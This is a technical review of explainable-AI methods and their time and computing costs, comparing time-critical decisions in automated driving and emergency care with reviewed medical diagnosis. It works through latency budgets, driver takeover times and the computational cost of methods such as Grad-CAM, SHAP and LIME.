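# Choosing explanation methods for AI decisions: time-critical uses in driving and emergency response, reviewed uses in medical diagnosis

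## What an explanation of an AI decision costs, and who needs it when

An explanation of an AI decision is information about why a system produced a particular output. Researchers have built many methods for generating these explanations, mostly under the name explainable AI (XAI). Some methods run in under a millisecond, while others take half a minute. The output may be a single phrase, or a picture or table that an expert has to study. The time available to generate and read an explanation depends on what has to happen after the system decides.

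When a car's software detects a pedestrian stepping off the kerb and brakes, it makes a *time-critical decision*, one whose value falls sharply if it has to wait for an explanation. If the car waits even a second, it may hit the pedestrian. When a hospital model flags a small spot on a lung scan as a possible nodule, a growth that may or may not be cancer, it normally makes a *reviewed decision*, one that a person can examine before or after acting on it without the delay causing harm. The radiologist can usually look at the spot, compare it with an older scan and overrule the model before anyone treats the patient. In an emergency department, however, the doctor may have only minutes to review the same scan.

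### What an explanation method produces

*Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020), a guide for newcomers to the field, defines an explanation as any information that helps a user understand, and tell others, why a model behaves as it does and how it reaches individual decisions. An explanation method is a procedure that generates this information. Its output usually resembles the data the model works on: a heatmap for an image classifier, highlighted words for a text model, or a set of rules for a model that works on a table of attributes.

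Suppose the hospital bought its nodule model from a supplier and wants to know why the model flags certain spots. A *post-hoc explanation* comes from a separate procedure run on the finished model. The procedure might blank out one patch of the scan at a time and record how much the output changes. The result is an *attribution*, a score for how much each region contributed to the output. Drawing these scores over the scan as a heatmap produces a *saliency map*. A *built-in explanation* is part of how the model reaches its output. Ras and colleagues describe a network called ProtoPNet that compares patches of a new image with patches it has learned from training images, and classifies the image by the weighted similarities. A nodule model built this way could show the radiologist which earlier examples the spot resembled, and those resemblances would be the actual grounds for the flag.

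All of this concerns one scan, so it is a *local* explanation. A *global* explanation covers the whole model. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that people need local explanations when they want a specific decision justified, and global ones when they want scientific understanding or are looking for bias. An engineer can study a global explanation of the braking software months before the car goes on the road, so it takes no time during driving, but it does not show why the car braked on a particular street in response to a particular shape.

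An explanation can also be convincing and wrong. *Faithfulness* is how well an explanation reflects what determined the output, and *plausibility* is how convincing it looks to a person. The US standards agency, NIST (2021), separates the two in its principles for explainable AI, under which an explanation should be understandable to its user and should correctly reflect the process that generated the output. A heatmap that highlights the nodule will satisfy most radiologists, but if the model responded to a printed marker at the edge of the image, the map is plausible and unfaithful. People are poor judges of how useful an explanation is, and perhaps of whether it is faithful. Ras and colleagues cite an experiment in which users' ratings of explanations did not predict how useful those explanations were to them.

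An explanation built into a model can also be unfaithful to how the model reached its decision. Many networks for text compute attention weights, which set how much each word counts, and researchers have often treated these weights as a ready-made explanation. Ras and colleagues review experiments in which the weights correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, along with later work that found conditions under which the weights do give some insight. Someone with two seconds to act can't check whether an explanation is faithful, so whoever builds a fast explanation has to establish its faithfulness in advance.

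### Four costs

Engineers tend to notice computing time first. *Efficient XAI Techniques* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that SHAP, a widely used post-hoc method, takes about 27 seconds to explain the classification of a single image of 32 by 32 pixels. Methods that train a second network in advance to produce the attributions in one pass take 0.4 milliseconds. Hardware has improved since, but that alone will not have closed a gap of nearly 70,000 to one. The time matters only if the explanation is on the *critical path*, the steps that must finish before the action can start. A car, for example, can brake first and compute its heatmap while it slows down.

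Reading time gets less attention, although it may be the larger burden for a person under pressure. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) found no real experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation in the work it covered; some researchers used a measure of complexity as a stand-in. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues ran such experiments in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018). They gave people an input, an output and a rationale, asked whether the three were consistent, and looked for the kinds of added complexity that slowed the answer most. The results in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) suggest that the length of an explanation and whether and how it introduces new concepts slow people more than how often a variable recurs. Participants in that study had no time limit. The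 researchers expect that a limit would turn slow answers into wrong ones, but they did not measure this.

Reading time also depends on what people have to do with the explanation. In the experiments reported in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), participants worked through models by hand and took longer as the number of operations rose, sometimes more than 30 minutes for a neural network. The same participants needed far less time to answer a "what if" question about a single prediction. So a local explanation is probably quicker to read, as well as closer to what a person in a hurry wants, though neither task much resembles glancing at a dashboard.

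In a 2021 study that Ras and colleagues summarise, however, people decided significantly faster with explanations than with the data alone. They were also slightly less accurate, but that difference was not statistically significant. The time saved does not by itself show whether the explanations led people to the relevant facts or encouraged *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

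An explanation method can also reduce the model's own speed or accuracy. A post-hoc method leaves the model unchanged, but may slow it down if both run on the same processor. A built-in explanation constrains the model's design, which can make its predictions less accurate. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a survey of surveys, report that interpretable models often predict just as well on structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of a patient's test results. Accuracy is more likely to fall when the relationship to be learned is complex and there is enough varied data to fit a complex model. Camera frames and chest scans look much more like this second case, so neither the carmaker nor the hospital can assume that a built-in explanation will leave accuracy unchanged.

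Building and testing the method also takes work. Saeed and Omlin cite a list of seven kinds of expense from earlier research, including explanation design, the creation and storage of audit logs, exposed trade secrets, slower release of new products, and conflicts with security and privacy. Methods that need little computation to run often take more work to prepare. A network that produces attributions in 0.4 milliseconds needs long training beforehand, and Chuang and colleagues warn that this could rule it out for a system that keeps learning while in service. They add that such a network may explain individual cases less accurately, because it has learned general patterns of explanation instead of working out each case separately.

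Testing an explanation method adds to its cost. For Doshi-Velez and Kim, the best evidence comes from real users doing the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, but these studies are also the most demanding to run. Studies of lay people doing a simplified task cost less, and Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest using such abstract tasks to find out which explanations people understand best under severe time constraints. A numerical proxy, such as the number of rules in an explanation, needs no participants, but it is only as reliable as the earlier human study that showed it tracks understanding.

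### Three recipients of the same decision

Saeed and Omlin describe explainability as giving insights to a targeted audience to fulfil a need. By that description, a decision has no single correct explanation, because audiences and their needs vary. Three audiences matter in driving and medical diagnosis: a program that checks the system as it runs, a person who must act now, and a person who reviews the decision later.

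The program is a *runtime monitor*, separate from the main system, that checks the system's outputs during operation and can trigger a fallback. In the car it has to finish within the *control cycle*, one round of sensing, deciding and steering or braking, which often takes about 100 milliseconds. Instead of a heatmap, it needs a few values it can test against a rule: the detected object's class, its position and the system's confidence. Ras and colleagues describe such checks, called model assertions, which are true-or-false tests on a model's recent inputs and outputs. A car that appears in one video frame, vanishes in the next and then reappears fails such a test. For the nodule model, the equivalent might be a check that the image is a chest scan of the kind the model was built for. This would follow NIST's principle that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed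 for and with sufficient confidence in its output.

These values are an explanation only in a loose sense, because no one gains any understanding from them. This usage has some precedent in what Saeed and Omlin call machine-to-machine explanation, where the proposed measure of success is whether the receiving machine performs its task better with the information than without it. That standard would work for a monitor, but the research they describe is about cooperating agents, and they present it as a direction for future work.

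Someone who must act immediately needs a brief explanation. No driver can read one within a single control cycle, so it cannot help with the decision to brake, but at most with what to do next. A safety driver whose car has just braked hard needs to know whether to take over, and "pedestrian, right" is about as much as anyone can absorb in that moment. A doctor with an unstable patient needs to know where the finding is and roughly how far to trust it. Ras and colleagues ask that explanations in such settings be easy to interpret and require little computation. These explanations should leave out detail, provided that what remains is faithful.

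A reviewer can spend hours on an explanation and needs more than a short label. An investigator looking into a late braking decision wants to know what the sensors registered, when the software first classified the shape as a person, and which inputs would have changed the outcome. Ras and colleagues write that doctors need enough detail to follow the reasoning behind a specific diagnosis, so a radiologist reviewing the nodule before treatment needs to know, for example, which features suggest cancer at a particular stage. If the model turns out to have been wrong, engineers will want to inspect the network itself for the cause, which may require a global explanation as well as one of the single case. A plausible but unfaithful explanation does the most harm at this stage, because it can lead people to end an inquiry too early.

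Some decisions may need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the examples of aircraft collision avoidance, ad servers and postal sorting. These systems act without human intervention, and either errors matter little or people trust the system after long study and use. Automatic braking seems to belong with these examples, but Doshi-Velez and Kim also argue that for complex tasks nobody can list every scenario in which a system might fail, and that explanations can help reveal the ones people missed. This is a good argument for explaining braking decisions to the engineers who review them, but not for asking the driver to read an explanation while the car is stopping.

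### Where the contrast between driving and diagnosis comes from

The idea that the use should determine the explanation method predates the comparison of cars with hospitals. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim listed several factors that might give two applications similar needs, including the time a user can spend on an explanation, and offered them as hypotheses to test. Their fast cases were decisions at the bedside and during the operation of an industrial plant, so medicine was initially classed as a fast use. Their slow cases were scientific work and the search for discrimination, where someone might willingly spend hours. A year later, *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* made the same distinction between an imminent disaster, which calls for a simple explanation, and a loan application, which leaves time for a more exhaustive one.

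Project explAIn's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, published in 2020, comes closer to a set of steps. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wrote it with The Alan Turing Institute, a research institute. The guidance sets out six tasks, the first of which is to choose priority explanations based on the domain, use case and impact on the individual. One chapter, the ICO's *What are the contextual factors?*, lists domain, impact, data, urgency and audience as the factors that affect which explanation people will find useful. The guidance is for organisations that need to explain their decisions to the people affected, which includes the patient with the nodule but not the safety driver or the runtime monitor.

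Also in 2020, Ras and colleagues supplied the terms "time-critical" and "decision-critical" for explanations. In a time-critical scenario, such as a vehicle sensing a hazard, the user must be able to take in the explanation and still have time to react. In a decision-critical scenario, the user must be able to inspect the decision deeply and trust that the explanation is faithful. A scenario can be both, as when a car brakes for a pedestrian, because the decision is urgent and its consequences are serious. Ras and colleagues concede that the literature seldom investigates the time-critical case and that few methods suit either. Their lookup tables for helping practitioners pick a method sort by type of data, problem and network, but have no column for time.

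Saeed and Omlin gathered open problems from 58 papers on explainable AI. Only two of those papers raised time constraints, and neither was peer-reviewed.

In their survey, Chuang and colleagues explicitly contrast autopilots, which need explanations in an extremely short time, with medical diagnosis, where timing is relatively flexible. The contrast takes up one sentence in a passage on open challenges. They call tolerance of latency "one criterion" for choosing an explainer, and elsewhere add the type of model and the performance the user requires. Together with the bedside example of 2017, the contrast also suggests that "medicine" may be too broad a category to guide the choice. Neither Chuang and colleagues nor Ras and colleagues give a maximum acceptable delay or a way to calculate one.

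## Working out how much time an explanation may take

The time an explanation may take depends on the latest moment the action can start and still work. For a braking car, this is the last point from which it can stop short of the pedestrian. For a doctor, it may be the point at which a treatment starts to lose much of its benefit. The designer measures the time from the event to that moment, then subtracts the time needed for sensing, computing the decision (*inference*), human response and the physical action. The remainder is the *latency budget*, the longest the explanation may take without making the decision too late.

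### Listing the steps

Yano and Azumi (2026), in *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*, trace these steps through Autoware, an open-source driving system. One chain of programs must work out where the car is within 20 milliseconds. A second chain, which a timer starts every 100 milliseconds, detects and tracks objects. Both feed a planner, and a control program on a 30-millisecond timer turns the plan into steering and braking. The first two chains run in parallel, so only the slower one adds to the total time. A new image may also have to wait for the next tick of a timer, which adds to the total. Yano and Azumi stress that the whole chain can be too slow even when every program meets its own deadline.

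Time estimates can easily leave out steps other than inference. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) installed several published driving models on a full-size laboratory vehicle and required each new plan within 1.2 seconds. One model, DriveVA, needed 1.03 seconds for inference, but the median time from camera reading to finished plan was 1.50 seconds because the system also had to convert and transmit images and wait for the next frame. DriveVA missed the deadline on every plan. For three of five models, inference times on the vehicle also differed from laboratory timings by more than 10 percent, even with the same type of processor and the same inputs.

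Once the steps are written down, the designer can check whether the explanation should be included. It has to be on the critical path only if a person or program needs it to choose or approve the action. A runtime monitor that can veto a steering command must receive the few values it checks before the command is sent, and a doctor who must approve a treatment needs some grounds for the decision. The safety driver of a car that brakes by itself doesn't need an explanation until the car has started braking.

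An explanation off the critical path can be produced before, during or after the action. Engineers can prepare short messages for foreseeable situations months ahead, so the car only has to select one. The car can compute a heatmap while it brakes, but Yano and Azumi note that programs on the same hardware compete for processors and memory, which makes their running times vary. The team therefore has to time the braking with the explainer switched on. Producing the explanation afterwards avoids that competition, provided the car has saved the inputs. The explanation may still have a deadline if the safety driver needs it to decide whether to take over.

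### What a delay costs a moving car

At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres a second, or 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds. A simple formula for the distance it needs to stop is

d = v²/2a + vL

where v is the speed, a the braking deceleration and L the delay between sensing and braking. On a dry road with a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the first term is about 12 metres. The second grows with every step on the critical path. The 27-second SHAP computation that Chuang and colleagues reported would add 375 metres if the car waited for it, and the 0.4-millisecond method about half a centimetre.

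The same formula also gives the time available. If the pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, the car has 13 metres, or about 0.93 seconds, to spare. As an illustration, sensing might take 50 milliseconds, inference and planning 250, control 30 and the build-up of brake pressure 200. That totals 0.53 seconds and leaves 0.4 for anything else. If the pedestrian steps out at 18 metres, the car has only 0.43 seconds, less than the 0.53 it needs, so it hits the pedestrian even without an explanation, and any further delay makes the impact harder. Since the designer can't choose the distance, the 0.4 seconds in the easier case is better kept as a safety margin than used for an explanation.

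The formula covers a single stop, but a delay also affects steering and every later correction. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, measured the combined effect in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their network turns camera images directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. They delayed each new command by a set time, keeping the previous one in force until then, and ran each configuration twelve times over four routes with varying traffic. With up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, the cars completed 92 to 100 percent of runs and collided in 0 to 25 percent. At 150 milliseconds, collisions rose sharply. At 200 milliseconds, the cars completed 0 to 8 percent of runs and collided in 83 percent or more.

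The experiment does not isolate the effect of delay, because Weng and Yun lengthened the control cycle to match delays of 100 milliseconds or more. A car with a 200-millisecond delay also received new commands only five times a second. The collapse reflects both changes, and the exact delay at which it occurs is probably specific to this network and these routes. Still, an explanation that the network had to finish before each command would affect the car in much the same way, since it would both delay the command and lengthen the cycle.

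Huang and colleagues also used CARLA, but set deadlines instead of adding delay. If a plan was late, the car kept applying its last command. With a 500-millisecond deadline, SimLingo, a model that produces text and a planned path from camera images, collided on 80 to 90 percent of routes. ORION, which needs about a second per plan, missed every deadline and never left the starting point. In another test, the researchers froze SimLingo's camera image in random bursts of up to three seconds while it kept replanning from the car's current speed and position. Collisions stayed close to their normal rate, so old images caused far fewer collisions than old commands on these routes, although the model still could not detect a pedestrian who stepped out during a freeze.

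This difference matters for slow models that generate explanations. A model's path can be somewhat out of date if a fast controller keeps steering along it using the car's current position. Huang and colleagues' laboratory vehicle worked this way, with a controller that ran every 10 milliseconds. A model called LTF completed all six trips when its plans were delayed by an extra 0.5 or 1.0 seconds, but with 2.0 seconds added, the safety driver ended both trips by taking over. Of the five models tested on this route under the 1.2-second deadline, the three that met it completed 14 of 15 trips and the two that missed it completed none of ten. One of those two was late by only 4 milliseconds, too little to explain its failures.

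These are the only delay results here from a real vehicle, and they come from short trips at no more than 4 metres a second, about 14 km/h. In 1.2 seconds, a car travels 4.8 metres at that speed and nearly 17 metres at 50 km/h, so the results do not support allowing 1.2 seconds for an explanation in city traffic.

### Planning for the slow runs

Average run time doesn't show how long the slowest runs take, and those are the runs that cause trouble. In *MLPerf Automotive*, Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues (2025) present an industry benchmark for the processors that run AI in cars. For the driving tasks, they report *tail latency* at 99.9 percent, the time within which 999 of every 1,000 runs finish. A stricter percentage would catch more of the rare delays but would take more runs to estimate, and they wanted companies to finish a test in about a day, not weeks. For a language model that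 answers passengers' questions, they chose 90 percent because nobody's safety depends on it.

If 99.9 percent of control cycles finish on time, a system running ten cycles a second will have one late cycle every 100 seconds on average, or 36 an hour. At 90 percent, it would have one every second. Huang and colleagues set their deadline at 95 percent, which would mean one late cycle every two seconds at this rate, though their vehicle planned much less often. If five steps in a row each finish on time in 99.9 percent of runs, all five are guaranteed to finish on time in only 99.5 percent. An explanation on the critical path adds another step, and its slowest runs matter more than its typical speed.

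Even the strictest of these figures allows some cycles to finish late. Yano and Azumi consider absolute timing guarantees impractical because running times vary too much with the scene and the hardware. Driving systems therefore have a fallback, such as the *minimal-risk manoeuvre*. In Autoware, this is an emergency stop that relies on fewer sensors and on duplicate software. If an explanation is late, the simplest fallback is to act without it.

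Driving systems have little time to spare even before they add an explanation. On the older data-centre processor that Shojaei and colleagues used for reference, a network that locates objects from six cameras had a tail latency of 100 milliseconds, which is a whole control cycle. A network that also predicts and plans took 614 milliseconds. Companies tune their systems to run faster than this, but often use the time saved to run a better model. Weng and Yun's network used coarser images, which are faster to process, on most of the route and switched to full resolution near traffic lights. It committed 15 red-light violations, compared with 42 when it used coarse images throughout. A designer could similarly compute explanations only when the driving situation leaves enough time.

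### The driver's share

Where a person has to act, the human response usually takes up most of the time. In a *conditionally automated* car, the driver may look away from the road until the car asks for help. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews how long drivers take from that request to their first deliberate steering or braking. The average over 129 earlier studies is 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers 38 metres. The averages of individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded in real cars, the average was 1.14 seconds, so simulator figures may not apply on the road.

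These averages are a poor basis for a time budget. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual times could be much longer than the study averages, and that collisions are the outliers. They add that the 129 studies measured how soon people took over, but not how well they then drove.

In most cars on sale today, the driver supervises all the time and often gets no request to take over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of such cars on real roads and reviewed 6,206 of them in detail. In 65.6 percent of the takeovers where drivers braked or steered, they started before the system disengaged. An explanation shown at disengagement would have come too late for that first response and might have distracted them at a bad moment.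 In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at disengagement, and in 78.5 percent of those the smallest time to collision was lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Many of the recordings came from volunteers who use an open-source driving system and may not represent drivers in general.

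*Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* gives a rule for whether a car should hand over at all:

(distance to hazard − safe distance) / speed ≥ reaction time + time to take the controls + time to stabilise the car

If the driver has less time than they need to take over and steady the car, the car raises its warning level and brakes or steers by itself. An explanation that the driver must take in first adds to the time needed. For example, at 50 km/h, with a hazard 100 metres ahead and a safe distance of 15 metres, the driver has 6.1 seconds. Assuming 2.7 seconds to take over and 2 seconds to steady the car, 1.4 seconds remain. A person who reads four words a second could read five words in that time. A twelve-word sentence would take three seconds, not counting the glance down and back. A driver who took 1.4 seconds longer to take over would have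 no time to read anything.

The time needed to read a heatmap depends on the image, the reader's training and what the reader has to decide. It can't be estimated from a word count, so a design team has to time its intended users at the real task. Reading time hardly matters for a driver, since even a quick look at a heatmap takes the eyes off the road. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, the meta-analysis behind the 2.72-second average, drivers took over sooner after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual request. This suggests using a tone followed by a few spoken words, although the analysis concerned alerts, not explanations.

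Earlier warnings would leave more time for an explanation. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* summarises studies in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning, reacted most safely with seven, and understood the situation best with 16 to 30. A useful explanation in words probably needs 16 to 30 seconds' warning, which suits a motorway exit or known roadworks. Liang and colleagues note that drivers may take very early requests for false alarms. A car can't give early warning of a sudden failure. In the road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars asked the driver to take over about half a second before they left their lane.

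### When more information is worth the wait

Often a later action still has some value, though less, so the designer has to weigh how much an explanation improves the decision against how much it delays it, rather than treat the time budget as a fixed limit. Horvitz and Barry (1995), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, worked out how to do this for the NASA Mission Control engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines. When an engine malfunctioned during a burn, an engineer with a screen full of readings to consult had to decide quickly whether to continue the burn, stop it or redirect fuel.

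In their method, a program with access to all the data decides which of it to show. Suppose that with the evidence E already on the screen, the engineer would choose action A, and that after also reading the further information e, the engineer would choose A′. For each choice the program calculates the *expected utility* (EU), the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability given all the data. It includes the delay, t(E) or t(E+e), that reading causes. The further information is worth showing only if

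EU(A′, t(E+e)) − EU(A, t(E)) > 0

Horvitz and Barry call the left side the net expected value of revealing information. The condition becomes clearer when rearranged:

EU(A′, t(E)) − EU(A, t(E)) > EU(A′, t(E)) − EU(A′, t(E+e))

The left side is the gain from the better choice if reading took no time, and the right side is the loss from the delay. If the engineer would choose the same action either way, the left side is zero, so the information is not worth showing before the action when delay causes any loss.

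In an invented example, a doctor must choose between treatments A and B for an unstable patient. The right treatment scores 100 points and the wrong one 20, and each minute of delay subtracts 6 points. From a short alert, the doctor thinks A is probably right. Given all the data, the probability that B is right is 80 percent, and a fuller explanation would persuade the doctor to choose B. A's expected score is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20 = 36 points and B's is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84, so switching to B gains 48 points. If the explanation takes two minutes to read, the delay subtracts 12 points and the net gain is 36. At eight minutes, the delay cancels the gain. At ten minutes, the delay subtracts 60 points, and the doctor would do better to act on the alert alone.

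If the explanation changes the decision in only one case in ten and doctors have to read it in every case, the average gain is 4.8 points but reading it loses 12, for a net loss of 7.2. If the program shows it only where it changes the decision, the average net gain across all cases is 3.6 points. An explanation can therefore be worth reading in some cases and still do harm if doctors have to read it in all of them.

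But the program identifies those cases by calculating the gain from its own probabilities, and if these are wrong, it may hide the reading that would have exposed the mistake. Horvitz and Barry let the engineers call up any data they wanted, and planned ways for the program to estimate how reliable its diagnosis was. This risk is a strong reason to keep the full explanation one click away in a medical system, where explanations are partly meant to help the doctor catch the model's errors.

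The rule also assumes that the user is an expert who draws the right conclusion from whatever is on the screen. For less experienced users, Horvitz and Barry replaced the single best action with a probability for each action the user might take, which they estimated with the help of expert trainers. This takes much more work than the simpler version, which they had built into a prototype that used colour to highlight critical readings. They reported that experts and trainees were enthusiastic about the system, but did not report whether its users made better decisions.

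*Explainable Human-in-the-loop Dynamic Data-Driven Digital Twins* (Zhang, Bahsoon and colleagues, 2022) uses the same trade-off to decide when to explain, assuming that an explanation makes a person more likely to succeed but slower to act. The hardest input to obtain is usually the loss caused by delay. *Time-Critical Action* (Horvitz and Seiver, 1997), which uses the triage and transport of injured patients as its example, proposes asking experts directly how much value an outcome loses with time. This is easier than modelling how a patient's condition develops.

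### Budgets by order of magnitude

The table gives time limits for explaining five decisions. Here, a stroke alert notifies a specialist that a scan may show a stroke, and a sepsis alert warns staff that a patient may be developing a life-threatening reaction to an infection. The limits are rough assumptions for a first design, not clinical targets, and a team should replace them with timings from its own vehicle, control room or ward.

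| Decision | Time from event to action | Time for an explanation before the action | What could fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control cycle in a car | 0.1 seconds | A few milliseconds for a monitor, none for a person | Object class, position and confidence |
| Emergency call | Minutes | Seconds | A short phrase |
| Stroke alert | Tens of minutes | Tens of seconds | The marked place on the scan and a confidence level |
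| Sepsis alert | About an hour | A few minutes | The main readings behind the alert and their recent trend |
| Routine scan | Days | Minutes to hours | A detailed explanation, with earlier scans for comparison |

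## What each kind of explanation method costs to compute

A time limit for an explanation only helps if the designer can tell which methods will meet it. Published timings are a poor guide, because they depend on the model, the processor and the software. The number of times a method has to run the model carries over much better. A *forward pass* is one run from input to output. A *backward pass* works back from the output to calculate its *gradient*, which is how much the output would change if an input or internal value changed slightly. It usually takes about as long as one or two forward passes. Once the designer has timed both on the intended hardware, the time for an explanation is roughly

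T = F × (time per forward pass) + B × (time per backward pass)

where F and B are the numbers of passes.

Multiplying the time for one run by the number of runs often overestimates the total, because a processor can run several inputs together as a batch. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) gives timings for a robot-control model on the Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles. A single run took 310 milliseconds and a batch of 20 took 677, whereas 20 separate runs would have taken 6.2 seconds. Memory limits the size of a batch, and a computer that is already driving a car has less memory free.

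Some built-in explanations need no extra passes through the model. The model in *ExMo* (Mainali, Psychoula and Petitcolas, 2022) is a list of if-then rules, so the rule that produces a prediction also explains it. According to *XAI-on-RAN* (2025), a paper on controlling mobile networks, computing attention weights typically takes under 10 percent of inference time for the kind of neural network it uses. Post-hoc methods need from one pass to many thousands.

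### Methods that use gradients

Grad-CAM is among the explanation methods that need the least computation. An image network turns a picture into a stack of small grids, or feature maps, each of which responds to a particular pattern. Grad-CAM uses the forward pass that the model needs anyway, then runs one backward pass from the score for the chosen class to the last layer of feature maps. The backward pass can stop there, well short of the input. Grad-CAM then averages the gradient over each map to get a weight, adds up the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

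Grad-CAM takes little computation, but its heatmaps are coarse. In ResNet-50, a common image network, the last feature maps have 7 by 7 cells, and the heatmap looks smooth only because Grad-CAM enlarges it. If a scan shows a chest 35 centimetres wide, each cell covers 5 centimetres, which is wider than any lung nodule.

*Integrated gradients* scores every pixel by moving in K equal steps from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image and calculating the gradient at each step. A pixel's score is its change in value from baseline to image, multiplied by the average of these gradients. The method uses an average because the gradient at the real image alone can be close to zero when the model's confidence is already near its maximum, even for pixels that raised it. The method needs K forward and K backward passes, and *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*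 (2026) uses 50 steps. The scores should add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and the baseline. If they don't, the method probably needs more steps.

The gradient of a single image can jump erratically from one pixel to the next. *SmoothGrad* addresses this by averaging the gradients of many copies of the image, each with random noise added. *Uncertainty Gating* uses 20 copies, which requires 20 forward and 20 backward passes.

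### Methods that rerun the model on altered inputs

LIME needs no gradients, so it works on a model whose internals the user cannot see. For an image, it divides the picture into regions, makes thousands of copies with random regions blanked out, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the output from which regions are present, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The formula's coefficients serve as the explanation. *Uncertainty Gating* uses 5,000 copies, so each explanation takes 5,000 forward passes.

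Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players. A feature's *Shapley value* is its average contribution to the output over all orders in which features can be added. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, give a formula that, in slightly different notation, is

φᵢ = (1/M) × Σ [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)] / C(M−1, |S|)

Here M is the number of features, and f(S) is the model's output given only the features in the subset S. The sum runs over every subset S that leaves out feature i, and C(M−1, |S|) is the number of those subsets that are the same size as S. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the method replaces the missing inputs with blank or typical values.

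Suppose a model estimates the chance that a nodule is cancer from its size, its edge and its growth since the last scan. Running it on all eight subsets gives these outputs, in percent:

| None | Size | Edge | Growth | Size, edge | Size, growth | Edge, growth | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 70 |

Size adds 20 points when the model has nothing else, an average of 30 when it has one other feature (40 with the edge, 20 with growth), and 40 when it has both. The Shapley value of size is the average of these three numbers, 30 points. The same steps give 20 for the edge and 10 for growth. The three values add up to 60, the full rise from 10 to 70. The formula in Chuang and colleagues' survey omits the factor 1/M, which would make every value here three times too large.

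Running a model on every subset of M features takes 2ᴹ forward passes, so three features require 8. With 13 features, there are 8,192 passes, which take 82 seconds at 10 milliseconds each. With 30 features, there are about a billion, which take 124 days. An image divided into a 14 by 14 grid of regions has 196 features and about 10⁵⁹ subsets, so no computer could run them all.

The usual solution is to sample. One approach draws random orders of the features and adds the features one at a time, which takes M + 1 passes per order. In the nodule example, the order size, edge, growth credits size with 20 points and the edge with 30. Three of the six possible orders rank the edge above size, so a single random order gets the ranking wrong half the time. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many passes. Pairing each order with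 its reverse speeds up sampling, including on real data. In the example, the reverse order (growth, edge, size) credits size with 40 points and the edge with 10, and averaging the two orders gives the exact values of 30 and 20. A single pair is exact here only because the example is so simple.

*KernelSHAP*, the version of SHAP behind the 27-second figure, samples subsets of features instead of orders. It fits one score per feature so that the scores in each subset add up as closely as possible to f(S) − f(none). In the example, the scores for size and edge add up to 50, which matches the model exactly. The scores for edge and growth add up to 30, but the model's output rises by only 20. No three scores fit every subset. The Shapley values are the best fit under a particular weighting of the subsets, given that all the scores must add up to the total rise. KernelSHAP needs one forward pass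 per subset if it fills in each missing feature with one fixed value. If it averages over 100 typical inputs, as *Uncertainty Gating* does, it needs 100 passes per subset, or 200,000 passes for 2,000 subsets.

### Trees and counterfactuals

Exact Shapley values are quick to compute for some models. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times its input, as *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) shows for the case where missing inputs count as zero. *TreeSHAP* also computes exact values quickly for models made of many decision trees, which are common for tabular data such as a patient's vital signs. The output at the end of a branch depends only on the few features tested along it, so the algorithm follows each branch once and counts how many subsets of each size lead to its end, without running the model on each subset.

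According to Chuang and colleagues' survey, TreeSHAP reduces the work of computing Shapley values from T × L × 2^M to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of end points per tree, M the number of features and D the depth. For 100 trees of depth 6 with 64 end points each, that is about 230,000 small steps, which should take an ordinary processor around a millisecond. A sepsis alert built on trees could therefore include exact Shapley values with almost no delay. The values are exact only for one way of treating missing features, commonly following both branches and weighting each by the share of training cases that went down it.

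A *counterfactual explanation* gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision, such as the change in blood pressure that would have prevented a sepsis alert. To find it, a program repeatedly changes the input a little, runs the model, and checks whether the decision has flipped and how far the input has moved. If the search uses gradients, each step takes a forward and a backward pass through the model. Further conditions, such as changing few features and only those that could change in reality, make the search slower.

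The number of steps a counterfactual search takes is hard to predict, which is a problem when there is a deadline. *Extremal Contours* (2025) uses a comparable search to find the outline of the image region that matters most. Over ten images on an RTX 3090 graphics card, the search averaged 8.6 seconds with a standard deviation of 2.5. Integrated gradients, which takes a fixed number of steps, averaged 0.099 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.005. Some counterfactual methods avoid the search by training a network to propose the changed input in one pass.

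### Explainers trained in advance

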